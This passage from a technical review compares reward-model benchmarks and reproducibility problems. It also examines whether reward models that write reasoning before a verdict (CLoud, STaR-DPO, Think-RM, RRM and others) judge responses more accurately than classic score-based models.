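| PPE votes | 70.6% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) | 67.2% (DeepSeek-GRM-27B) | 67.7% (GPT-4o) |
| PPE correctness | 75.1% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) | 73.7% (J1-Llama-70B) | 69.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| RMB | 81.2% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) | 73.0% (RM-R1, 32B) | 73.8% (GPT-4o) |

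The last column is out of date except in the first row. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, score about 65% on RewardBench 2, far below Qwen3.5-27B. Today's strongest general models would probably do better on PPE and RMB too. The scores in the classic column may also be too low in the last three rows, because the Llama-based Skywork model beat the Qwen-based version by about six points on RewardBench 2.

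The best result on RewardBench 2 comes from a general-purpose model given extra guidance and tools. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a written evaluation procedure and a library of criteria, checklists and tools that it could open when needed. Its score rose from 81.1% to 85.0%, and to 86.0% when it also had material specific to each item. When they pasted the general library into the prompt instead, the score fell to 77.7%. A larger model wasn't necessarily a better judge, as the much larger Qwen3.5-122B scored 79.0% without these aids.

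A reward model's accuracy can vary widely between categories. The Skywork model that scores 84.1% overall gets 98% on Focus but only 66% on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores lower overall, at 79.5% in Malik and colleagues' tests, but gets 90% on mathematics, compared with Skywork's 78%.

Whether a model ranks as best can also depend on which other models a paper includes. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) reports 55.0% on precise instructions for its own model and 41.9% for the best of the others it compares. Both are below Skywork's 66.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.9%.

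### When the user asks for something different

*UXBench Pro* (2026) points out that RewardBench 2 and RMB mainly measure correctness or usefulness for training, not whether a reward model can follow different users' preferences. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests a simple version of that ability, in which the prompt makes clear what the user wants.

They started with 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model call compared the four and produced four new prompts, each meant to suit exactly one response. In a task about armed robbery, a short, formal response suits a prompt for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a prompt for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt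 and always ranked the responses in the same order would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time.

Of 24 model set-ups, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 70.0%. It picked the intended response out of four 49.2% of the time, but scored 78.2% on RewardBench 2. Qwen3-235B, a general model that ranked all the responses at once, was the most accurate at picking from four, at 49.3%.

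Rephrasing the prompt changed many of the rankings. Zhou and Li worded each prompt three ways without changing its meaning and counted how often a model put all four responses in the same order every time. Skywork did so in 58% of cases and Qwen3-235B in only 16%, although the two were equally accurate. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model that rated each response separately, had a pairwise accuracy of 44%, which is below chance, probably because tied ratings count as errors here.

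The drop from 78% to 49% overstates how badly reward models follow stated preferences. RMGAP's responses are meant to be equally correct and to differ only in style, so they are harder to tell apart than the responses in RewardBench 2. Language models also wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality control, while people inspected a random 20% of the data. Zhou and Li acknowledge that rankings might change if people wrote the prompts and responses.

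### Why repeat runs give different scores

Lambert's team also released a program that lets anyone run a reward model on a preference dataset. In *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, on the newsletter Interconnects, the maintainers describe a user who ran one model three times on the same data and got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%. The user had changed only the batch size (the number of texts the computer processes at once), which shouldn't affect the result.

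The maintainers found several causes. One type of model handled batches wrongly, so five copies of the same text got scores from −1.98 to −2.74. Software that shortened long texts sometimes cut off the end marker, where a classic reward model's score is taken. Some users had the wrong chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. Rounding errors also vary with batch size and can change which of two close scores is higher.

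Turning off the shortening and moving the padding (filler that makes texts the same length) to the left made results more stable. Even then, a strong reward model scored 76.4% with a batch size of 1 and 77.6% with a batch size of 20, a difference of 11 pairs out of 985. The maintainers concluded that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable on most results of this kind. A one-point lead on a leaderboard may therefore not hold up when the test is run on another computer.

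General models used as judges are even more sensitive, because their verdicts depend on the judging prompt. On PPE correctness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 68% with one standard prompt and 59% with another. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style skews a reward model's judgment of content, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 61.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Wang and colleagues report 74.5%. Both papers report 67.1% for InternLM2-7B, a classic reward model that needs no judging prompt.

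Researchers also change the scoring rules while keeping the benchmark's name. Three papers from 2026 show how much "RewardBench 2" can vary:

- *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, sets aside 500 of the other prompts to develop its method, and averages three runs.
- *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only mathematics and safety, and splits each set of four responses into three pairs, which raises the chance score from 25% to 50%.
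- *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* counts ties as errors, where Malik and colleagues give partial credit.

Leaving out the Ties subject can change how models rank. In Malik and colleagues' results, the Llama version of LMUnit, a judge from Contextual AI, beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 80.5% to 78.4% when averaged over all six subjects. Without Ties, Skywork leads by 79.5% to 78.5%.

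Copying scores from paper to paper can also mix up different measures. Wang and colleagues list their own model at 78.0% on RMB and GPT-4o at 73.8%, in a column headed "pairwise". But 73.8% is GPT-4o's overall score in Zhou and colleagues' results, which includes the harder best-of-N lists. GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy was about 81%. Wang and colleagues' detailed RMB results for their model average about 70% on the overall measure, so GPT-4o is ahead on both measures.

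## How does a reward model that reasons first work, and did the early ones beat classic models?

Three papers from 2024 tested whether written reasoning makes a reward model more accurate. Each trained reward models with and without reasoning, from the same starting model and on largely the same data. Two found that reasoning helped, mainly on unfamiliar material, and one found that it hurt. Leaderboard scores can't show the effect of reasoning because the models on a leaderboard also differ in size, starting point and training data.

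### How Critique-out-Loud works

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, suspected that classic reward models are less accurate because they judge a response in a single pass, since language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps. Their model, CLoud, keeps the part of the language model that writes text, which classic reward models leave unused, and adds a score layer beside it. CLoud reads a prompt and one response, writes a critique several paragraphs long, and then computes a score from all three.

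Training has three steps:

1. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes a critique of every response in the training data. Its instructions ask for strengths, weaknesses and missing information, but no number. The future reward model learns to imitate these critiques.
2. The reward model writes its own critique of every training response, and these replace the larger model's critiques.
3. The score layer learns from preference pairs with the self-written critiques attached.

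The third step uses a joint loss:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen, critique) − r(rejected, critique)) + λ × critique loss

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that each score now also depends on a critique. The second term, the critique loss, is high when the model assigns the critiques low probability, which helps the model keep its ability to write them while it learns to score. The weight λ worked best at 1.25 for the smaller model and 0.75 for the larger one. The critic isn't told which response won, so it can't simply repeat the label in its critique.

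### CLoud against classic models

Ankner and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They took prompts from two public collections that cover chat, instructions and reasoning, and had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each. Llama 3.1 405B then chose the better response, so the reward models learned to predict a language model's preferences rather than people's.

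"Critique-out-Loud Reward Models" compares CLoud models with classic ones, each trained with two random seeds and tested on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. CLoud beat the classic model by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 points at 70B, and it led in all four categories. With this many pairs, the sampling error on the difference is about one point, so the choice of test items can't explain the gains. On chat and safety, the 8B CLoud model also beat the 70B classic one.

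All of these models were weak for their time, though. CLoud averaged roughly 76% at 8B and 83% at 70B, when ArmoRM, also an 8B model, already scored about 90%. On the hard chat pairs, both 8B models scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The gains in best-of-N sampling were smaller. For each of 500 difficult user prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote up to 16 responses and a reward model picked one. Llama 3.1 405B then compared the pick with a response from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. With 16 responses to choose from, the 8B CLoud reward model's picks won 1.84 percentage points more often than those of the 8B classic model, or about nine of the 500 prompts. The difference between the 70B reward models was 0.89 points, or about four prompts.

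Some shrinkage in the gain is natural here because two reward models often pick the same response, and a slightly better pick rarely turns a loss into a win against a much larger model. This test was also closer to the training data than RewardBench was. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the responses for both training and the test, and Llama 3.1 405B supplied the training labels and judged the test. A classic reward model may need less help on such familiar material. The result also shows only better prediction of Llama 3.1 405B's preferences, since no person was involved at any point.

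CLoud also had more informative training data than the classic model. For every response, it received a long critique written by a model 6 to 50 times its size, while the classic model was trained only on which response won. Part of CLoud's gain may come from training on these critiques rather than from writing its own at test time. Ankner and colleagues report no control that would separate the two effects, such as a reward model trained on the same critiques that scores without writing any.

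One of their examples shows that a correct verdict can follow a bad critique. The problem asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, which is −2. In its critique of a response that answered −1, the 8B model accepted −1 as the only valid solution. Its critique of the correct response consisted mostly of requests for more explanation. A person who judged the model by these critiques would have counted the example as a failure, but the correct response scored 0.0027 and the wrong one −0.0149. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the correct response only a 50.4% chance of being preferred.

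An outside test found almost no advantage for CLoud. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of CLoud and a classic model from Gemma 2 27B, using the same preference data. Their CLoud model averaged 68.7% over four benchmarks, and the classic model averaged 68.6%. It wasn't an exact replication, because they used separate models for the critique and the score.

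### Why the critiques must be the model's own

The second training step looks like a detail, but CLoud's advantage depends on it. Ankner and colleagues also trained a version that skipped it, so the score layer learned from Llama 3.1 405B's critiques and then had to work with the reward model's own at test time. RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B, and the best-of-16 win rate fell by 3.31 and 1.56. Subtracting these losses from the original gains gives:

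| Lead over the classic model, in points | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | Best-of-16, 8B | Best-of-16, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud trained on its own critiques | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| CLoud trained on the larger model's critiques | −0.95 | +2.81 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

Without the second step, CLoud would have lost to the classic model in three of the four comparisons.

The likely reason is that the score layer learns how much weight to give a critique. Suppose that responses praised by Llama 3.1 405B are correct 90% of the time, but those praised by the 8B model are correct only 65% of the time. A score layer trained on the larger model's critiques learns to reward praise heavily, so it gives too much weight to the 8B model's praise at test time. Training on the 8B model's own critiques teaches it to give them less weight and to rely more on the response itself.

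### Averaging over several critiques

CLoud's critiques involve some randomness, so the same response can get a different score each time. A simple refinement is to write N critiques of a response, score it with each, and average the scores. The computation required grows in proportion to N.

Ankner and colleagues found little benefit from averaging over as many as 16 critiques. Only RewardBench's reasoning category improved, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model, and best-of-N sampling didn't improve. In the reasoning category, the 8B model gained consistently only on solutions one or two sentences long. On longer ones, using more than eight critiques made it less accurate.

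Averaging removes only the errors that vary from one critique to the next. For example, suppose a random critique leads to the right verdict 60% of the time on one pair and 40% of the time on another. A majority vote of five critiques is right 68% of the time on the first pair but 32% on the second, so the average accuracy stays at 50%. Repetition makes a model more consistent, but it improves accuracy only if the model is usually right on more pairs than it is usually wrong.

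The scores must also vary between critiques for averaging to make a difference. In Liu and colleagues' version of CLoud, averaging the scores from eight critiques added only 0.3 points, because the scores barely changed even when the critiques changed a lot.

### Generative Reward Models

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, used an LLM judge with no score layer as their reward model. It reads both responses, writes its reasoning and ends with "A" or "B". They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which can already do this when asked, and trained it to reach the right verdict more often. They didn't need critiques from a stronger model, because they could use the label on each pair to check whether the judge's own reasoning led to the right answer.

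They used the label in two ways. One method, STaR-SFT, keeps the reasoning that reached the labelled verdict, discards the rest and trains the judge to imitate what remains. The other, STaR-DPO, also learns from the failures. It sets reasoning that reached the label against reasoning that missed it on the same pair, and minimizes

loss = −ln sigmoid(s(right) − s(wrong)), where s = β × ln(probability now / probability before training).

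This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but the "score" of a piece of reasoning is how much more likely the judge has become to write it. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in that likelihood. Training ran for three rounds, each with new pairs and reasoning written by the latest version of the judge.

Mahan and colleagues present the method as a way to match human judgements, but GPT-4 had rated the responses in UltraFeedback, their main dataset of 61,000 pairs. These are the results after training on it, with a majority vote of 32 wherever the judge reasons:

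| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, verdict only | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Untrained judge, reasoning first | 67.8% | 75.2% |
| Classic model | about 73–74% | below 78.9% |
| Trained judge, verdict only | about 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Trained judge, STaR-SFT | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Trained judge, STaR-DPO | 73.6% | 82.6% |

Reasoning raised the untrained judge's score by about 15 points on both tests. On familiar data, the models trained on the labels scored about the same whether they reasoned (STaR-DPO) or not (the classic model and the verdict-only judge). STaR-DPO scored higher than the others only on RewardBench, which was new to all of them. Most of its lead came from safety, where it scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%.

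STaR-SFT barely changed the judge, probably because it trained the judge on text it was already likely to write. STaR-DPO also showed the judge what to avoid. For a request to name two ocean animals, the untrained judge preferred an answer that listed three over one that listed two, because it was more detailed. The STaR-DPO judge chose the answer that listed two.

With a single piece of reasoning, STaR-DPO's accuracy on RewardBench was 79.2%, only 0.3 points above the judge that wrote no reasoning. Voting across 32 separate assessments of each pair added the other 3.4 points. So the gain on unfamiliar data is real, but at this size it depended on a lot of extra computation.

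The contrast was sharper when Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. Models without reasoning reached about 94% on held-out pairs, ahead of STaR-DPO at 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning category, the classic model fell below 50% and the verdict-only judge scored 70.8%, while STaR-DPO scored 87.2%. The classic model had evidently learned features that predicted the winner in UltraInteract but were of little use elsewhere. STaR-DPO lost some general ability, scoring 75.0% on the other RewardBench categories, compared with 78.0% for the untrained judge.

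The source of the reasoning also mattered. One variant gave the model the right verdict, had it write an explanation, and trained the judge on these explanations. This judge matched STaR-DPO on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, at 73.2%, but scored only 69.5% on RewardBench, below the untrained judge. A judge trained to imitate reasoning written entirely by GPT-4 did worse than STaR-SFT, scoring 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round of reasoning and the judge wrote its own in the next two, the scores rose to 71.7% and 78.3%.

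In one exception to this pattern, a judge that began with reasoning from Llama 3.1 70B and then switched to its own fell from 77.1% to 63.4% on RewardBench over the three rounds. Self-written reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee good results on new data.

A judge that only picks winners can't directly score a single response for reinforcement learning. Mahan and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry formula can be run backwards. If the judge prefers a response to a fixed reference response with probability p, then

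score = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 77% gives a score of 1.2. If the probability comes from counting votes, 24 votes out of 32 give a score of 1.1. A unanimous vote gives an infinite score, so a developer would have to cap it.

### HelpSteer2-Preference

The conflicting result comes from Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which used human labels and human explanations. For each prompt, three to five annotators usually rated two responses separately, chose the better one, marked how much better it was and wrote a justification. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

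They trained several reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The classic ones learned either from the preferences, with a Bradley-Terry loss, or from the separate helpfulness ratings. The Pairwise Justifier is a judge that writes a justification in the style of the annotators and then names the better response. Its overall RewardBench score was the lowest of the trained models in this table:

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
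|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, ratings then preferences | 93.7% | 98.0% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Classic, ratings only | 93.0% | 97.2% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Classic, preferences only | 91.5% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| Judge, verdict only | 90.0% | 96.1% | 80.0% | 93.1% | 90.9% |
| Judge, justification first | 88.1% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Untrained judge | 84.0% | 97.2% | 70.2% | 82.8% | 86.0% |

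The fairest classic baseline is the one trained only on preferences, because the judges didn't use the ratings. Weighting each pair's loss by how strongly the annotators preferred the winner raised its overall score from 91.5% to 92.7%. A further adjustment brought the model in the top row to 94.1%, the best RewardBench score of any model at the time. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, so the figures for all the trained models are probably slightly too high.

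The two trained judges differ only in whether they write a justification, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence about reasoning. The judge that writes one scored 1.9 points lower overall. The verdict-only judge scored 1.5 points below the plain Bradley-Terry model, which suggests that choosing between two responses in words is harder to learn than scoring each one separately.

The loss varied by category. On hard chat, the category closest to the training data, the judge that wrote justifications beat both the verdict-only judge and the Bradley-Terry model by about two points. On reasoning, it trailed them by 6 and 13 points respectively and scored slightly below the untrained judge. The annotators had compared general chat responses, and the way they explained their preferences was apparently a poor guide to checking mathematics and code.

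The judge's score rose from 86.1% to 88.1% when it trained on all the usable justifications for each pair instead of one. Training it on every pair in both orders added 1.3 points, probably by making it less sensitive to which response came first.

The justifications also increased the amount of computation the model needed. A classic reward model needs about as much computation as generating one word fragment, while a justification can require generating hundreds. Training took 32 hours on an eight-GPU machine, four times as long as for the Bradley-Terry model.

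### Why the results conflict

The most convincing explanation is that the models learned from different sources of reasoning. CLoud trained its score layer on its own critiques, and STaR-DPO trained on its own reasoning, sorted by whether it reached the labeled verdict. The Pairwise Justifier was trained to imitate text that people had written, and no step replaced that text with the model's own or tested whether it led the model to the right verdict.

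The annotators were also explaining a choice they had already made. Most stated their preference in the first sentence and gave reasons afterwards. Wang and colleagues moved the verdict to the end for training, but the text still didn't show how to reach a decision. The result resembles Mahan and colleagues' variant that explained a known verdict, which also did well on familiar material and badly elsewhere. In both papers that favour reasoning, the versions closest to Nvidia's design were the ones that did badly. None of the three papers trained a CLoud or STaR-DPO model on Nvidia's pairs, which would settle the question.

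The strength of the classic models probably matters as well. The classic 70B model that CLoud was compared with averaged about 77% on RewardBench, which left critiques much more room to help than the 91.5% scored by Nvidia's plain Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Nvidia used carefully filtered human labels and a newer starting model that had already been trained to follow instructions. Ankner and colleagues started from models without that training, so learning to write critiques may have given CLoud general skills that the classic model lacked.

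Nvidia's judge also had less training data, with fewer than 7,000 pairs for learning both to write justifications and to reach a decision, compared with 61,000 in UltraFeedback and more than 100,000 in CLoud's training set. Wang and colleagues caution that a larger or more structured set of justifications might lead to a different conclusion.

Scores are harder to compare across papers when the labels come from different sources. On the hard chat pairs that people labelled, Nvidia's best model came within about two points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a classic model whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. On those GPT-4 labelled, it was 11 to 19 points behind. As on RewardBench 2, training on GPT-4's judgements may raise a model's score without bringing it closer to people's preferences. This has little effect on comparisons within each paper, because the rival models learned from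 the same labels, but it is a reason not to rank CLoud or STaR-DPO against Nvidia's models by overall score.

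## On which tasks does reasoning make a reward model more accurate?

Written reasoning helps most when a judge can find the error by working through the response, as in mathematics and logic, and much less when the verdict depends on a fact, rule or taste the judge lacks. The evidence is better than it was in 2024 because newer reward models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and many language models now have a reasoning mode that researchers can switch on and off.

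### Learning to reason from the verdict alone

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduces RRM, a judge that reads a prompt and two responses, writes a long chain of reasoning and then picks the better response. Its training needs no example critiques, because its reward is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasoning.

*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added a warm-up before reinforcement learning because its starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had no training in long reasoning. QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, judged each of a set of human-labelled pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference ten times. Dropping the pairs on which it never reached the labelled verdict left about 6,000. For each remaining pair, Llama learned to imitate the longest reasoning that had reached that verdict. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1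 for a verdict that matched the label and 0 for any other.

One step of that training works like this:

1. The model judges the same pair eight times. Its sampling is random, so the reasoning and the verdicts vary.
2. Each attempt earns 1 or 0. Suppose five are right. The average reward is then 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.52.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. That gives +0.72 for each right attempt and −1.21 for each wrong one.
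4. The algorithm makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage is +2.47, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Rewards of +1 and −1 would produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, because the division removes the difference in scale.

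In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) split the judgement into two rounds, after finding that an earlier reasoning model wrote only a little about each of many criteria. Their model, BR-RM, first picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes likely problems. It then rereads the responses with those problems in mind. The model loses 10 points for a wrong verdict and 100 for a badly formatted answer.

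### Gains over models that don't reason

Hong and colleagues trained a classic reward model from the same starting model on the same 6,000 pairs. They tested both on RM-Bench and on HelpSteer3, a newer set of human preferences:

| Test and subject | Classic model | Think-RM |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 59.5% | 72.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 88.3% | 91.5% |
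| RM-Bench, code | 53.9% | 54.7% |
| HelpSteer3, code | 72.9% | 80.3% |
| HelpSteer3, general | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| HelpSteer3, science and technology | 69.6% | 67.9% |

Think-RM leads by 6.8 points overall on RM-Bench and by 1.4 on HelpSteer3, where the entire gain comes from code. On RM-Bench, however, the gain is smallest on code, where both models score barely above chance, and reasoning can't help much if the model is too weak to find the bug.

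The classic model was trained on very little data. It scored 78.1% on RewardBench and Think-RM scored 86.4%, but ArmoRM, a classic 8B model trained on other data, scored about 90%. The comparison therefore shows that reasoning helps when labels are scarce, but not that it beats a well-trained classic model. Think-RM also had the advantage of imitating a reasoning model four times its size. That imitation alone brought it to 75.2% on RM-Bench. Reinforcement learning barely changed this score, but it cut the average output from 3,229 tokens (word fragments) to 1,799 and raised accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs from 74.9% to 81.5%. The classic model scored 75.6% on those pairs.

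Hong and colleagues also found that one long chain of reasoning was more accurate than a vote over many short ones. They trained a judge to imitate the short human justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference and took a majority vote of 16 of its critiques. The 16 critiques totaled 1,535 tokens, close to the length of one Think-RM chain, but the vote was right on 68.1% of RM-Bench pairs, compared with 75.1% for Think-RM.

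*Reward Reasoning Model* has a cleaner control for the reasoning itself. DirectJudge starts from the same model as RRM and trains on the same data, but gives its verdict without reasoning. These are their RewardBench scores:

| Category | DirectJudge 7B | RRM 7B | DirectJudge 32B | RRM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
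| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |

RRM's only large, consistent gain is in the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. In the other categories, it loses about as often as it wins. Its overall lead is two points at 7B and less than one point at 32B.

A classic model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, also did well on that category, scoring 98.1%. Its overall score of 94.3% was three points above RRM 32B's. But RRM 32B did better on harder material. It picked a correct answer from 32 responses on 89.8% of the competition problems in PPE's MATH set, compared with 56.3% for Skywork. On GPQA's science questions, the figures were 61.1% and 44.0%.

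One possible reason is that a classic model can learn to recognize the source of RewardBench's reference solutions without checking the mathematics, a clue that PPE lacks. But RRM also differs from Skywork in its starting models, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and in its training data, which included right and wrong answers to checkable questions, many of them mathematical.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

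Switching a model's reasoning mode on and off avoids differences in training altogether. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders:

| Category | 0.6B, off → on | 1.7B, off → on | 4B, off → on | Computation at 4B, on / off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% | 1.47 |
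| Hard chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 1.87 |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 1.50 |
| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% | 2.45 |

Reasoning added 19 to 21 points on mathematics and code at every model size. On hard chat, which contains many trick instructions, the gain grew with model size, from 2 points to 19. The smallest model stayed below 50% there even with reasoning. On easy chat, only the weaker models had much room to improve.

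Reasoning produces these gains partly by making the judge more consistent. A judge that changes its verdict when the two responses swap places is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it gets half credit for that pair. With reasoning off, the 4B model was consistent on 76.4% of the mathematics and code pairs that Jayarao and colleagues sampled. The other 23.6% account for about 12 of its 23 points of error, and reasoning cut that loss to about 2. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from reducing the effect of order, and the rest from correcting verdicts that were wrong in both orders. By the same calculation, only about 4 of the 19 points on hard chat are due to order.

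Reasoning also sometimes turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. On hard chat, the 4B model judged 22.5% of pairs correctly only with reasoning on, and 4.0% correctly only with it off. On safety, the figures were 6.2% and 2.7%.

For safety, clear instructions helped more than reasoning. When Jayarao and colleagues gave the 4B model a written rubric describing a proper refusal, it scored 95.3% without reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning but no rubric. The 1.7B model gained even more from the rubric, reaching 84.5%, but the 0.6B model did slightly worse. Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on a policy, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it hasn't been given one.

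The test mostly compares long reasoning with short reasoning, because the 4B model evidently still wrote a short explanation with reasoning "off", unlike a classic reward model. Generating text accounted for 16% to 23% of its computation in that setting, far more than a one-letter verdict would need.

The same applies to Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, who asked for a justification in both modes. They tested models that judge responses to questions about images. People had compared each pair of responses on several criteria, such as factuality, logic or conciseness, and the judge had to predict the choice on one criterion at a time. The set has 1,000 such judgements on open-ended tasks and 425 on tasks with checkable answers:

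| Judge | Open-ended tasks, off → on | Checkable tasks, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 59.1% → 61.0% | 62.0% → 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 54.2% → 60.6% | 56.9% → 70.7% |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 65.4% → 65.1% | 71.4% → 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 65.5% → 64.9% | 71.4% → 73.9% |

The 8B models gained more accuracy with reasoning than the larger ones did, and usually gained more on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones. The largest gains were Qwen3-VL's, but its two versions were trained differently, so reasoning may not account for all of the difference. Only InternVL3.5 uses the same weights with and without reasoning. If its two modes disagree on three judgements in ten, chance alone can shift the difference in accuracy by about five points on the checkable tasks and three on the others, so none of its changes in accuracy is clearly more than chance.

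Reasoning had a clearer effect on how the smaller InternVL3.5 handled conflicts between criteria. On open-ended pairs where people preferred one response for, say, completeness and the other for factuality, the model also favoured different responses on different criteria 62% of the time with reasoning on and 45% with it off. Without long reasoning, it more often favoured the same response on every criterion.

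"Checkable" also has an unusual meaning here. Xiong and colleagues kept only pairs of solutions whose final answers were both right or both wrong, so the judge could not identify the better solution just by solving the problem and had to compare their quality.

### Legal questions and the limits of reasoning

Reasoning made almost no difference on legal questions. In October 2026, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, published 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Rules or a language model scored the responses against criteria written by legal annotators, and a person then confirmed each preference. Five models took the test with reasoning on and off:

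| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1% | 74.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning usually helps, but the average gain is only 0.6 points. Even if judgments with and without reasoning differed on only one pair in ten, chance could shift the difference in accuracy by about 1.7 points either way. Qwen3-4B gained 1.7 points here, compared with an average of 10.5 across the four RewardBench categories.

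Missing knowledge probably explains much of this. When Huang and colleagues gave the judges a reference answer, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.1% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 86.9% to 91.8%. A judge without knowledge of a statute can't deduce what it provides from two conflicting answers, however long it reasons, but a mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to check the solution.

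On the legal test, the classic model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 78.1%, about the same as the 8B version of BR-RM, a reasoning model, at 78.3%. The difference is one or two pairs, and both models were built on Qwen3-8B. Two smaller reasoning models did much worse, with RRM 7B at 69.2% and RM-R1 7B at 68.2%. Qwen3-8B itself beat them both without any training as a judge. Jiao and colleagues report that BR-RM had the best overall results across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, but that advantage did not carry over to law.

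Huang and colleagues then trained a classic model and a reasoning judge on the same 39,000 legal pairs, which GPT-5.2 had labelled with the help of reference answers. The reasoning judge learned by reinforcement learning on its verdicts. The better design depended on the starting model:

| Starting model | Untrained judge | Classic model | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
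| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 65.8% | 72.6% | 70.8% |

With only 6,000 of the pairs, the classic model trailed by 8 points when built on Qwen3-8B and led by 9 when built on Qwen2.5. Unlike Qwen2.5, Qwen3-8B could already reason at length before this training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the kinds of reasoning that a model already produces sometimes, which is presumably why Hong and colleagues gave Llama a warm-up first. A comparison on one starting model therefore can't establish which design is better in general, even with identical data.

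### What reasoning costs

Think-RM generated an average of 1,125 tokens for each HelpSteer3 pair and 1,799 for each RM-Bench pair. Language models process a whole prompt at once but generate one token at a time, so generating these tokens takes much longer than the amount of computation suggests. At 50 tokens per second, 1,799 tokens would take 36 seconds. Running many judgements in parallel shortens the total wait but uses more hardware.

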